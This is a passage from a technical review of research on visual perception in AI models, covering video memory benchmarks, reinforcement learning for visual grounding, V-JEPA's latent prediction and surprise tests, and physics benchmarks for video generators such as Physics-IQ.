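The gain from surprise at ten minutes is also small. Most of the scores are multiples of one-sixtieth, so there were probably about 60 questions per video length. The difference between 38.3% and 45.0% would then be four questions.

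NoSense stayed at about 95% on four-hour videos. Cambrian-S also uses a SigLIP2 encoder, so the encoder's features were probably good enough to answer nearly every question. The failure came later, in what the system stored and how the language model used it. This resembles the readout failures seen with probes in still images.

In a reply that Udandarao and colleagues reproduce, the Cambrian-S team compares NoSense to using a search function to find a phrase hidden in a long document. The search succeeds without showing whether a model can read the document. The team also meant the recall test for systems that do not know the question while they watch, and NoSense knows it. That is a fair objection to NoSense as a model of memory. But four separate frames still contain the answer, so a high score does not prove that a system has understood the space.

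The critics' counting test is more damaging. They repeated each ten-minute video back to back, which adds no new objects. With two repeats, Cambrian-S's score dropped from 42.0% to 3.6%, and with five it was zero. Its counts grew in proportion to the repeats because it treated every return to a room as a new room. The Cambrian-S team accepted this as a known limitation and said it had left revisits out of its own test because they make a general solution much harder. In the paper, Yang and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and describe their benchmark, dataset and model as limited in quality, scale and generality.

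*Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (Gu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the test built from 442 unedited real-world videos, some longer than four hours. On its 6,980 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4%, GPT-5.4 scored 34.5% and Cambrian-S scored 34.2%. Guessing would score 25% on three of the four tasks. Most models received only 128 frames per video, or about one every 18 seconds for a video of average length (39 minutes). An object could appear and disappear between frames, so some of the errors may come from missing input.

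Other researchers have tried to improve memory without next-frame prediction. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) describes a system that updates itself as it processes video, and reports that it counts better on VSI-Super than the systems compared with it. In the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, Yuki Asano of the University of Technology Nuremberg argues that a bigger transformer trained in the current way will not be enough, and that a visual system needs memory that stores information at several timescales.

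### Practice on computer screens

Cambrian-S trained on questions much like those in its main test. It is harder to tell whether practice on one visual skill carries over to others. In *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026), Yao, Qiu and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B, to find elements on computer screens. Each example pairs a screenshot with an instruction, and the model must give the point to click. Software generates the screens, so the exact position of every target is known.

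The models could crop a region, receive it enlarged and then look again. They first imitated successful attempts by a stronger model, then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward depended on both the final click and whether the crops overlapped the target. Training skipped updates for crops unrelated to the target, even when the final click was right. This addresses a weakness of the *BabyVision* training, in which a lucky guess received the same reward as a careful trace.

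The researchers then tested the models on PerceptionBench, whose questions do not involve screens. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 46.6% before training, 52.6% after imitation and 59.7% after reinforcement learning. The 35-billion-parameter model scored 38.6%, 42.1% and 45.1% at the same stages. Reinforcement learning also raised the larger model's scores on high-resolution images and on charts by two to three points. It improved counting in both models by six to eight points but did not help with depth and three-dimensional structure.

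When the reward depended only on the final answer, training raised the 35-billion-parameter model's score on screens from 78.6% to 79.2% and lowered its PerceptionBench score from 42.1% to 40.9%. Both changes are small, but the full reward raised the PerceptionBench score by three points, so rewarding where the model looks seems to have made the skill transfer.

The researchers trained only the language model and kept the vision encoder frozen, which tests the readout explanation in a way the studies of low-level vision did not. The gains support that explanation, but much of the benefit came from enlarging the crops. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 59.7% with enlarged crops and 52.2% with crops at their original size. Its score of 46.6% before training was for answering directly, without crops, so the 13-point rise reflects both better choices about where to look and a larger picture.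 The seven points from reinforcement learning are a cleaner measure of the effect of training, because the model had the same crop tool before and after.

### Whether reinforcement learning improves perception or reasoning

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, examined the same problem across four models and 17 benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they collected the questions that the model got wrong and tried two kinds of help. In one, a stronger model described the picture without seeing the question, and the original model tried again with that description. In the other, the original model described the picture and the stronger model answered from that description. They then calculated:

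$$\text{perceptual headroom} = \frac{|P|}{n}, \qquad \text{reasoning headroom} = \frac{|R|}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers, $P$ is the set that the better description corrected, and $R$ is the set that the better reasoner corrected. If a model gets 100 questions wrong and a better description corrects 40 of them, its perceptual headroom is 0.4. A question can belong to both sets.

Reinforcement learning helped less on benchmarks where better perception could raise scores a lot, and more where reasoning accounted for a larger share of the correctable errors. This pattern held for two training algorithms and two model sizes. With a standard algorithm that rewards correct final answers, Qwen3-VL-4B rose from 30.3% to 37.1% on MathVision, a set of math problems with pictures, but only from 24.8% to 25.7% on PerceptionBench. The 2-billion-parameter version rose from 13.5% to 18.1%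 on MathVision and fell from 22.7% to 21.3% on PerceptionBench.

A description in words may not convey the exact course of a tangled line, so the method could understate how many errors are perceptual for such pictures. The researchers found that models answer almost as well from their own descriptions as from the image, with an average loss of 0.1 to 3.4 points, but this does not show that the descriptions capture details the model missed.

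Yang, Chen and colleagues argue that a reward for the final answer trains the model's attention to the image only indirectly, through the words it produces. In their method, the model attempts each question eight times, and training pulls the attention patterns of the weaker attempts towards that of the best one. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 27.9% on PerceptionBench with this method, and 29.1% with a rival method that adds a reward for perception. Both beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but a gain of three or four points leaves most of the errors uncorrected.

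### Late and early fusion

Cambrian-S and the Qwen3-VL models start from separately trained parts. Some developers now train models on images and text together from the start, hoping to integrate vision more fully.

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, define the two recipes by timing. In late fusion, developers pretrain a language model on text, then attach a vision encoder and continue training on images with text. In early fusion, they mix the two kinds of data from the first step. Other researchers define the terms differently. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) counts LLaVA, which has a separately trained encoder, as early fusion because the image enters before the language model's first layer.

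Liew and colleagues compared the recipes on the same total amount of data, using models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters. Late fusion models predicted image captions better, while early fusion models predicted ordinary text better. Late fusion's advantage on captions shrank with the square root of model size, so a model 18 times larger keeps less than a quarter of it. Its disadvantage on text did not shrink. Liew and colleagues therefore recommend early fusion for large models, especially since better caption prediction did not raise scores on vision benchmarks.

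They also measured how much text helps a model learn to predict captions. Their formula treats the useful amount of data as

$$D_{\text{useful}} = D_{\text{caption}} + w\,D_{\text{text}}$$

and the best fit for $w$ was 0.013. A thousand tokens of text were worth about 13 tokens of captions. This favours the missing-data explanation, at least for captions, because extra text was almost no substitute for pictures with words.

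Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of early and late fusion on low-level vision, such as tracing lines or counting crowded shapes. Adding such tests to the experiment by Liew and colleagues would not settle the matter, because both of its recipes use a ready-made SigLIP2 encoder. If that encoder has already dropped a detail, earlier fusion will not recover it.

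## V-JEPA: video models that predict features instead of pixels

Cambrian-S added latent prediction to a model whose vision encoder stayed frozen, so the objective could not change which details the encoder kept. The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022, uses latent prediction to train the encoder itself. Meta released a version for video, V-JEPA, in 2024, then V-JEPA 2 in 2025 and V-JEPA 2.1 in 2026. All three learn from video without captions or labels. If LeCun is right about the objective, their encoders should pick up facts about the physical world that encoders trained on other objectives miss.

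### How V-JEPA learns

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe the training. Each clip has 16 frames and lasts about three seconds. Software cuts it into 1,568 patches, each covering 16 by 16 pixels across two frames. A training step then has five parts:

1. Software hides large blocks of the picture for the whole length of the clip, so the model cannot copy a hidden area from another frame.
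2. The context encoder turns the visible patches into vectors.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, uses those vectors to predict the vectors of the hidden patches.
4. The target encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the actual vectors of the hidden patches.
5. The training measures the difference and adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

The loss, the number that the training tries to make small, is

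$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\, p_\phi(f_\theta(x)) - f_{\bar\theta}(y) \,\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the visible part of the clip and $y$ the hidden part. $f_\theta$ is the context encoder, $p_\phi$ the predictor and $f_{\bar\theta}$ the target encoder. The bars with the subscript 1 mean that the loss adds up the absolute differences between vectors, not pixels.

The training does not adjust the target encoder to reduce the loss. Its weights $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the context encoder's weights $\theta$:

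$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \alpha\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

At the start, $\alpha$ is 0.998, so each step moves the target encoder 0.2% of the way towards the context encoder. By the end of training, $\alpha$ rises to 1 and the target encoder stops moving.

### Why the features could collapse

This loss can reach zero without the encoder learning anything, if both encoders give the same vector for every patch of every video and the predictor always outputs that vector. Researchers call this collapse. Many world models avoid it with a decoder, a network that rebuilds the observation from its compressed version. A decoder can't rebuild different scenes from one constant vector. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes this general design. V-JEPA has no decoder because LeCun wants to avoid rebuilding pixels.

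V-JEPA depends on the slow target encoder instead. The context encoder has to match vectors that it cannot change directly, and in practice this keeps the vectors varied. Collapse is still possible, since giving the same vector for every input would have a loss of zero. Garrido and colleagues planned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, over 112,500 steps but stopped training after 90,000, because the very small rate at the end would have let the two encoders partly collapse.

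LeWorldModel, which Lucas Maes, LeCun and others released in March 2026, penalises collapse directly. It predicts what a scene will look like after a given action. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, describe its training as latent prediction plus a term called SIGReg:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SIGReg}}$$

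SIGReg measures how far a batch of vectors departs from a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A collapsed encoder outputs identical vectors, which have no spread, so it gets a large penalty even though its predictions are perfect. With this term, LeWorldModel does not need a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

### Leaves in the wind

LeCun proposes predicting vectors because some visual details, such as the carpet texture in his example, are impossible for any model to predict. Leaves on a windy day pose the same problem, because nobody could tell from one second of video where each leaf will be in the next.

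Take a single pixel at the edge of a leaf that is equally likely to be dark (0) or bright (1) in the next frame. A model that has to predict its value with the smallest average squared error should answer 0.5, a grey that never occurs. Its error is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0-0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.5)^2 = 0.25$$

More training cannot reduce this error. Across thousands of leaves, such errors can make up a large part of the loss, and the model uses some of its capacity on them. An encoder trained by latent prediction can leave the positions of the leaves out of its vectors. It may still record that there is a tree and that its leaves are moving, which the predictor can get right.

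The same freedom to leave out details that are hard to predict could be a weakness in low-level vision. A two-pixel gap between two circles is one such detail, and an encoder that left it out would make prediction easier. Tests like BlindTest could show whether V-JEPA does this, but its published tests mostly concern events in video.

### Measuring surprise

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists show them two similar scenes, one of which contains an impossible event, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible scene, which psychologists take as a sign that it violated an expectation.

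Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, gave video models a version of this test. As in Cambrian-S, they measured surprise by comparing the predicted and actual features of later frames, but they used absolute differences, as V-JEPA's loss does. A video's score is its average surprise. When two videos differ only in the impossible event, the impossible one should score higher, and guessing would be right half the time. V-JEPA had been trained only to fill in hidden blocks, not to predict the future, and the researchers did not train it further for the test.

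V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes with balls and screens. It scored 66% on GRASP, another computer-generated set, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed scenes. Garrido and colleagues also tested VideoMAEv2, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and all three did barely better than networks with random weights.

VideoMAEv2 is the closest comparison because it also learns by filling in hidden parts of a video, but it predicts their pixels. It is not a video generator, so its low score does not show that a generator such as Veo 3 would do badly.

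Qwen2-VL and Gemini answer only in text, so the researchers tested them differently, showing them both videos and asking which one broke the laws of physics. In 10% to 15% of cases, Gemini replied that both were plausible, which the researchers counted as an error. A model could also detect something odd but fail to express it in text, so these scores are weaker evidence about perception than VideoMAEv2's.

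V-JEPA's scores on IntPhys are less impressive because people make so many mistakes on it that it is a poor test for a gap rooted in perception. On the larger private test, people picked the wrong video in 12.5% to 30% of pairs, depending on the property, while V-JEPA was wrong in less than 0.3%. V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects continue to exist out of sight, but no better than untrained networks on solidity and collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a model may have to handle objects to learn about them.

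They also varied the training data, which bears on the missing-data explanation. V-JEPA scored close to chance when trained only on short clips of people handling objects, and best when trained on tutorial videos, such as cooking lessons. The amount of video mattered much less. Trained on 128 hours of tutorials, less than 1% of the time a four-year-old has been awake, V-JEPA scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. But training repeated those videos many times, for the equivalent of 30 years of viewing.

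### IntPhys 2

Four months later, Meta published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,416 videos made in a game engine, with realistic lighting, cluttered backgrounds and, in many cases, a moving camera. Each impossible event breaks one of four rules: objects keep existing, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and cannot pass through one another.

The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that has a brick obstacle in one pair of videos and none in the other. In each pair, the ball keeps going straight in one video and changes course in the other. Going straight is impossible when the obstacle is there, and changing course is impossible when it isn't. A model that always gives one path the higher surprise score is therefore right half the time. The table gives the accuracy of some of the models on both tests.

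| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 | IntPhys 2, private videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | learned features | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | learned features | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | compressed codes | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | masked pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | text | | 53.8% | 53.2% |
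| People | | | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA scored nearly perfectly on IntPhys but close to chance on the new videos, which people found easy. Its IntPhys score therefore depended on the simplicity of the scenes. The models' scores in the fourth column are slightly inflated, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. They ran the models on the private videos only once. The chat models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better.

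Limited memory may explain some of V-JEPA's failure. The videos last about ten seconds and hide objects for longer than earlier tests did, while V-JEPA processes three or four seconds at a time. Once the last view of an object is outside that window, the model has no information that would make the object's failure to return surprising.

Cosmos complicates the claim that learned features matter most. It predicts the codes of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, so its features come from reconstruction. It still scored 85% on IntPhys, close to V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2 scored lower on IntPhys than its predecessor, even though it trained on more than a million hours of video.

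### Four video encoders under the same conditions

A surprise score depends on the predictor as well as the encoder. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, May 2026) compared the encoders alone. It tested V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism, a Google model that learns by matching videos with text and by filling in masked parts. Each encoder has about 300 million parameters and stayed frozen. A small classifier of the same design was trained on each encoder's vectors to name the action in a clip. The comparison also included the original V-JEPA, to see what more training data had changed.

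The Something-Something v2 dataset has 174 kinds of action, such as pushing something from left to right, and the EGTEA Gaze+ dataset has first-person video of people cooking. For the corruption test, the researchers blurred, pixelated, distorted or brightened the clips, or added noise or snow.

| Encoder | Something-Something, clean | Kitchen, clean | Kitchen, strongest corruption | Similarity of forward and reversed clips |
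|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 71.8% | 79.2% | 62.9% | 0.58 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 70.1% | 74.7% | 56.6% | 0.41 |
| V-JEPA | 70.3% | 64.3% | 48.9% | 0.39 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.8% | 54.0% | 37.0% | 0.62 |
| VideoPrism | 29.9% | 34.1% | 14.9% | 0.85 |

The V-JEPA encoders stayed well ahead under corruption, but most of their lead already existed on clean video. At the strongest setting, V-JEPA 2.1 kept 79% of its clean accuracy and VideoMAEv2 kept 69%. The difference was larger when input was missing. When the researchers blanked out half of the small blocks in each kitchen clip, V-JEPA 2.1 was right 61.1% of the time and VideoMAEv2 8.8%. Both V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 were trained with hidden patches, so that alone does not explain the gap.

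VideoPrism's vectors hardly changed under the same treatment. On Something-Something, their similarity to the vectors of the intact clips stayed above 0.98, but accuracy fell to 2.7%. So vectors can be stable because they contain little information that distinguishes one action from another.

The test of pretended actions used 1,992 clips of 22 kinds, such as someone pretending to pour from a cup. The hand moves much as it would in a real pour, and the clue may be that no liquid comes out. V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 each beat VideoMAEv2 on all 14 kinds that involved small objects, although VideoMAEv2 learned to rebuild pixels and might be expected to be better at such details. Their lead was larger where the clue was a lack of contact. People who pretend may also exaggerate their movements, which would make the clips easier to identify. An older pixel-reconstruction model trained on the labelled clips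 was about as accurate as V-JEPA 2 with its encoder frozen, so a model that learns from pixels can still tell real actions from pretended ones.

To test for the direction of time, Alrasheed and colleagues played clips backwards, which leaves every frame intact. A reversed clip of someone opening a fridge looks like someone closing it, so an encoder that registers direction should give it a different vector. The researchers combined two measures:

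$$\text{score} = r \times (1 - c)$$

Here $r$ is the share of changed answers that switched to the opposite action, and $c$ is the similarity between the forward and reversed vectors. On Something-Something, V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 scored about 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and nine times as high as VideoPrism. On the kitchen clips, $r$ was 0.77 for V-JEPA 2, 0.61 for VideoMAEv2 and 0.43 for VideoPrism. Part of V-JEPA 2's lead therefore comes from vectors that changed more when the clips were reversed. V-JEPA 2.1's similarity of 0.58 is close to VideoMAEv2's 0.62.

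Alrasheed and colleagues attribute this result to V-JEPA learning to predict later parts of a video from earlier ones. But Garrido and colleagues describe training in which the hidden blocks last for the whole clip and prediction has no fixed direction in time. They also tried hiding the end of each clip, and V-JEPA did slightly worse on IntPhys. The difference between the encoders is real, but its cause is uncertain.

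Data alone do not explain the ranking. V-JEPA 2 trained on 11 times as many clips as the original V-JEPA, which raised accuracy by about ten points on the kitchen clips but did not improve it on Something-Something or on judging the direction of time. The gains on the unfamiliar kitchen footage fit the missing-data explanation, while the results on time suggest that the objective matters. The encoders still differ in resolution, clip length and the content of their training data, so Alrasheed and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the objective's effect. They could check only the original V-JEPA's score against a published figure, and the two were within a point of each other. They could have missed a fault in how they set up the rival models.

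They also tested whether better vectors help with action. For each frozen encoder, they trained the same small predictor on a simulated robot arm, and a planner used its predictions to choose movements. The arm opened a drawer or closed a door in 59 of 60 attempts with V-JEPA 2.1 and in 21 of 60 with VideoMAEv2. When images were corrupted or partly hidden, it succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts with V-JEPA 2.1 and in 1 of 180 with VideoMAEv2. The planner had help from intermediate images of an expert doing the task. On clean images, the arm also closed the door in 27 of 30 attempts with an untrained predictor, so that task did not require a world model.

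### When prediction error follows the path and not the physics

V-JEPA's encoder could represent motion well even if its prediction error is a poor measure of what is physically possible, and Hristov and colleagues tested whether this was the case in November 2026. Some researchers already use such errors to choose the most plausible of several generated videos, so it is important to know what raises them.

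The main experiment uses simulated clips of a ball falling towards a platform that is either solid or has a gap under the ball. With each platform, the ball stops at platform height in some clips and keeps falling in others. Stopping is normal on the solid platform and impossible over the gap, and the reverse is true of continuing to fall. For each of 256 variations of the scene, a large version of V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 frames and predicted the remaining 36.

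The error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. The impossible event's error was 0.0069 higher than the possible event's over the gap and 0.0067 lower on the solid platform, so averaging the two cases would have hidden this pattern.

Hristov and colleagues then used separate scenes to choose an error threshold above which a clip would count as impossible. Averaged over possible and impossible clips, this rule was 53.9% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 80.7% over the gap and 27.1% on the solid platform, where it classified every normal clip as impossible. A single threshold is a harder test than comparing two matched videos because the error also depends on how difficult the scene is to predict.

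The pattern is consistent with a model having learned that falling balls keep falling but not that solid objects stop them. This fits an earlier finding by Garrido and colleagues that the original V-JEPA scored 98.1% on GRASP's questions about support, where unsupported objects should fall, but did no better than untrained networks on solidity. Hristov and colleagues tested only one kind of synthetic scene, and they do not conclude that V-JEPA 2 lacks physical knowledge.

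The error also changed for other reasons unrelated to physics. On videos of simulated collisions, a smaller V-JEPA 2 model had a higher error when one frame was repeated throughout a clip than on the original moving clip, although nothing impossible happens in a still picture. Shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered the error slightly. In a simulated task where a blue disc pushes a grey block, giving LeWorldModel the reverse of the action that had occurred raised its error, so its predictions do depend on actions. Recolouring the scene by a matched amount raised the error more. Colour can be useful in this task because it shows which object is the pusher, but recolouring did not move the objects or make anything impossible happen.

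A linear probe tests how much information the encoder itself holds. Hristov and colleagues trained one on V-JEPA 2's vectors for IntPhys 2 videos, and it distinguished possible from impossible events 57.9% of the time, compared with 49.2% for a large VideoMAEv2. The same kind of probe identified how the researchers had changed a video's colours or brightness 97.7% of the time. In BlindTest, probes recovered answers that the full models got wrong, but here the probe did about as well as V-JEPA 2's surprise score (57.5%). The probe had only 57 scenes to learn from, so it may have missed information that a larger one would find. If it missed nothing, a better readout would hardly help, and the encoder would have to learn more about solid objects in training.

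## Video generators and tests of their physics

A model that learns by latent prediction can leave out whatever it cannot predict, but a video generator has to produce the whole picture, including every leaf. Developers who favour generators expect this harder task to teach physics, because a video of a falling cup looks wrong if the cup doesn't fall as a real one would.

### How a diffusion generator learns

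Most current generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. At each training step, software takes a real clip and mixes random noise into it:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clip, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $t$ is the noise level. At level zero the clip is clean, and at the highest level almost nothing of it remains. The network receives $x_t$, the noise level and a caption $c$. In a common version of the training, it predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error:

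$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

Suppose one value in the clip is 0.8, the noise is −0.5, $\alpha_t$ is 0.6 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.8. The network receives 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. If it predicts noise of −0.4, the implied clean value is (0.08 + 0.8 × 0.4) / 0.6, or about 0.67. The network cannot work out the clean value from 0.08 alone, so it has to use the surrounding picture, the other frames and the caption. To do this well, it has to learn how things usually move.

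To make a new video, the system starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of several steps. A number called the seed sets the starting noise, so different seeds give different videos for the same request. Some generators also take a first frame or a few seconds of video to continue. Most generators, including Cosmos, work on the compressed codes of an autoencoder, and a decoder turns the finished codes into pixels.

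This procedure avoids the impossible grey that a single best guess gives for a pixel at the edge of a leaf. The first estimate is close to grey, but the starting noise tips it slightly towards dark or bright, and each later step builds on the last until the pixel is clearly one or the other. Averaging therefore does not spoil finished videos, but the network still has to use capacity to learn how leaves might move in order to draw any of them.

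### OpenAI's claim for Sora and the first tests

OpenAI introduced its video generator Sora in early 2024 with a report titled *Video Generation Models as World Simulators*. According to *A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators and world models for robots, OpenAI presented video generators as simulators of the physical world.

Such claims rest on the idea that predicting how a video continues requires knowing how things behave. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of juice poured into water, where the next frames depend on how the colours mix. Language models are a precedent, since they picked up grammar by predicting text. The main objection is that a model trained on recordings never intervenes, so it cannot easily tell what causes an event from what merely accompanies it. Another, raised by Wu and Wu, is that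 the model might learn only what events look like.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in simple simulated scenes, such as colliding balls, where the correct motion is known exactly. With enough data, the generators learned specific laws within the range of their training examples. Outside that range, they tended to copy the nearest example they had seen. Researchers have also proposed another account, in which a generator drifts towards one typical value whatever the request:

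$$\hat\theta = \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_0$$

In the equation $\hat\theta = \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_0$, $\theta$ is the requested value, $\theta_0$ the typical one, $\hat\theta$ the one in the video, and $\alpha$ the weight of the request. Suppose a generator was trained on videos with gravity between 5 and 15 m/s², and a user asks for 25. A generator that copies the nearest example would give 15. One that drifts towards Earth's 9.8 would give 12.8 if $\alpha$ were 0.2.

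Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, checked both accounts on three open generators. They requested a physical value, for instance by naming the Moon or Jupiter in the prompt, then tracked the object in the video and calculated the value from its path. The same measurement was almost exactly right on videos from a physics simulator. CogVideoX-5B's thrown balls followed smooth, believable arcs, but the gravity those arcs implied depended on the seed, and each seed gave nearly the same value whatever gravity was requested. DynamiCrafter's balls lost almost no height when they bounced, however bouncy they were supposed to be.

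This matches neither account, since both assume that the result depends only on the request. It also shows a weakness of tests based on whether a video looks natural, because a smooth arc with the wrong gravity would pass. The evidence covers only plain synthetic scenes, which look little like the models' training videos, and models that run on a single processor. Khanbayov and Kurban also discarded videos whose motion fitted no law well, which left only a quarter of DynamiCrafter's videos within the ordinary range of values.

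### Physics-IQ and its real-world ceiling

Motamed and colleagues built the Physics-IQ benchmark by filming 66 scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, from three angles each. They staged and filmed each scene twice under the same conditions, producing 396 eight-second videos. Two real runs never match exactly, so the similarity between them sets the highest score a model can reasonably reach.

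The model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of them, and usually a description that does not give away the outcome. It then generates the next five seconds. Software marks the pixels where something moves in the real and the generated video and measures their overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

$M_{\text{real}}$ and $M_{\text{gen}}$ are the sets of marked pixels. If the generated video also shows the dominoes behind the duck toppling, it adds motion that the real video lacks, and the overlap falls. Two other versions of the measure also account for when the motion happens and how much there is, and a fourth measure compares the pixels directly. On the basic measure, two real runs overlap by 0.678. The best model, Google's VideoPoet, reached 0.204, or 30% of the overlap between real runs.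 The final score combines all four measures and is scaled so that a pair of real runs scores 100.

Motamed and colleagues tested realism separately by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro a real video and a generated one and asking it which was generated. The table gives four of the eight results.

| Generator | Input | Physics-IQ score | Gemini picked out the generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | three seconds | 29.5 | 77.3% |
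| Lumiere | three seconds | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | one frame | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | one frame | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora's videos were the hardest to tell from real ones, but they scored lowest on physics. This was partly because Sora often cut to another camera angle despite instructions to keep the camera still, which lowers the score sharply. Across the eight models, realism and physics showed no significant correlation, though eight is too few to rule one out. In a failure unrelated to the camera, Runway Gen 3 made a candle appear when a burning match went into a glass of water, and had the match light it.

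The ceiling on Physics-IQ scores is also too high for a model that receives only one frame. A still picture of a ball leaving a pipe does not show the ball's speed. The ball rolls at a similar speed in both real runs, so each run predicts the other better than any model could from the picture. Starting from one frame lowers scores considerably. The generator MAGI-1 scored 55.2 when it continued three seconds of video and 29.8 when it started from a single frame. Physics-IQ has no human score, because people cannot draw five seconds of video, so it does not directly measure a gap between models and people.

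### Scores for generators in 2026

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* (June 2026). They found unclear or wrong descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos, and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. They corrected the descriptions, removed the stray movement, and changed the scoring formula so that each video counts equally. The table shows how six generators, each starting from one frame, scored before and after these changes.

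| Generator | Original test | Verified test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

The best score from a single frame on the original test rose from 22.8 in the first study to 35.4, but generators remain far below even a lenient reading of the ceiling. Rankings depend on the details of the test. Wan 2.2 came first on the original version and third on the corrected one, and rewriting the prompts alone doubled Sora 2's original score from 12.7 to 25.3, mostly by stopping unwanted camera movement.

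Sora 2's score also fell over time. With the original prompts and scoring, it dropped from 42.8 in October 2025, soon after the model's release, to 12.7 in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues ran further checks to make sure the drop was real, but they do not explain it. A score for a commercial service may therefore apply only to the version running on the day of the test.

*Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark organised by physical law, found that generators did better on scenes that involve a single law, such as gravity or momentum, than on scenes that involve several in sequence. Generators often failed to carry quantities from one stage to the next, such as the speed of a ball at the bottom of a ramp, which determines what happens when it hits another ball. They also did worse on filmed scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same.

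### Veo 3 and what a convincing video proves

Geirhos's examples of Veo 3 outlining objects and solving mazes come from *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), which he wrote with Wiedemer and colleagues. "Zero-shot" means nobody trained the model on the task. The user supplies a picture and an instruction, and the generated video contains the answer.

A correct route through an unfamiliar maze is fairly good evidence of perception, because the route has to fit the walls in that particular picture, so their positions must have reached the part of the model that draws. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because a generator gives a different answer for each seed, and one success might be the best of many attempts. Establishing reliability would require a success rate on mazes that researchers chose in advance, compared with the rate for guessing. The three image generators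 tested in *BabyVision* failed every maze, but they were different models. Solving a maze also doesn't require any understanding of physics.

A realistic video of a physical event is limited evidence that the generator has learned the physics. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of a falling apple. The model may have generated the fall because nothing supports the apple, or because the prompt mentioned falling. Some systems also have a language model expand the user's prompt, so the physics can come from the language model. In the tests by Rädsch and colleagues, prompt expansion added only about one point to Cosmos3-Nano's score. Leaving the outcome out of the prompt removes most of the doubt about where the physics came from, and so does changing the scene, for instance by putting a table under the apple and checking that the apple stays up.

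### V-JEPA 2 as a judge of generated videos

A generator that makes a physically wrong video might make a correct one from a different random seed, so one failure does not prove that it cannot model the physics. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, used this to improve generators' output without further training. Their method, from Meta and several universities, generates up to 16 videos for each request and keeps the one with the lowest V-JEPA 2 surprise score.

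This shifts the choice strongly towards the best candidates. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the generator produces video $x$, and $F$ is the share of its videos that V-JEPA 2 finds more surprising than $x$, then picking the best of $N$ gives

$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\,F^{\,N-1}$$

With 16 candidates, the best possible video has a weight of 1, a video that beats 90% of the others has a weight of $0.9^{15}$, or about 0.2, and a median video has a weight of about 0.00003. The researchers also tried steering, which adjusts the video slightly while removing noise to lower the surprise.

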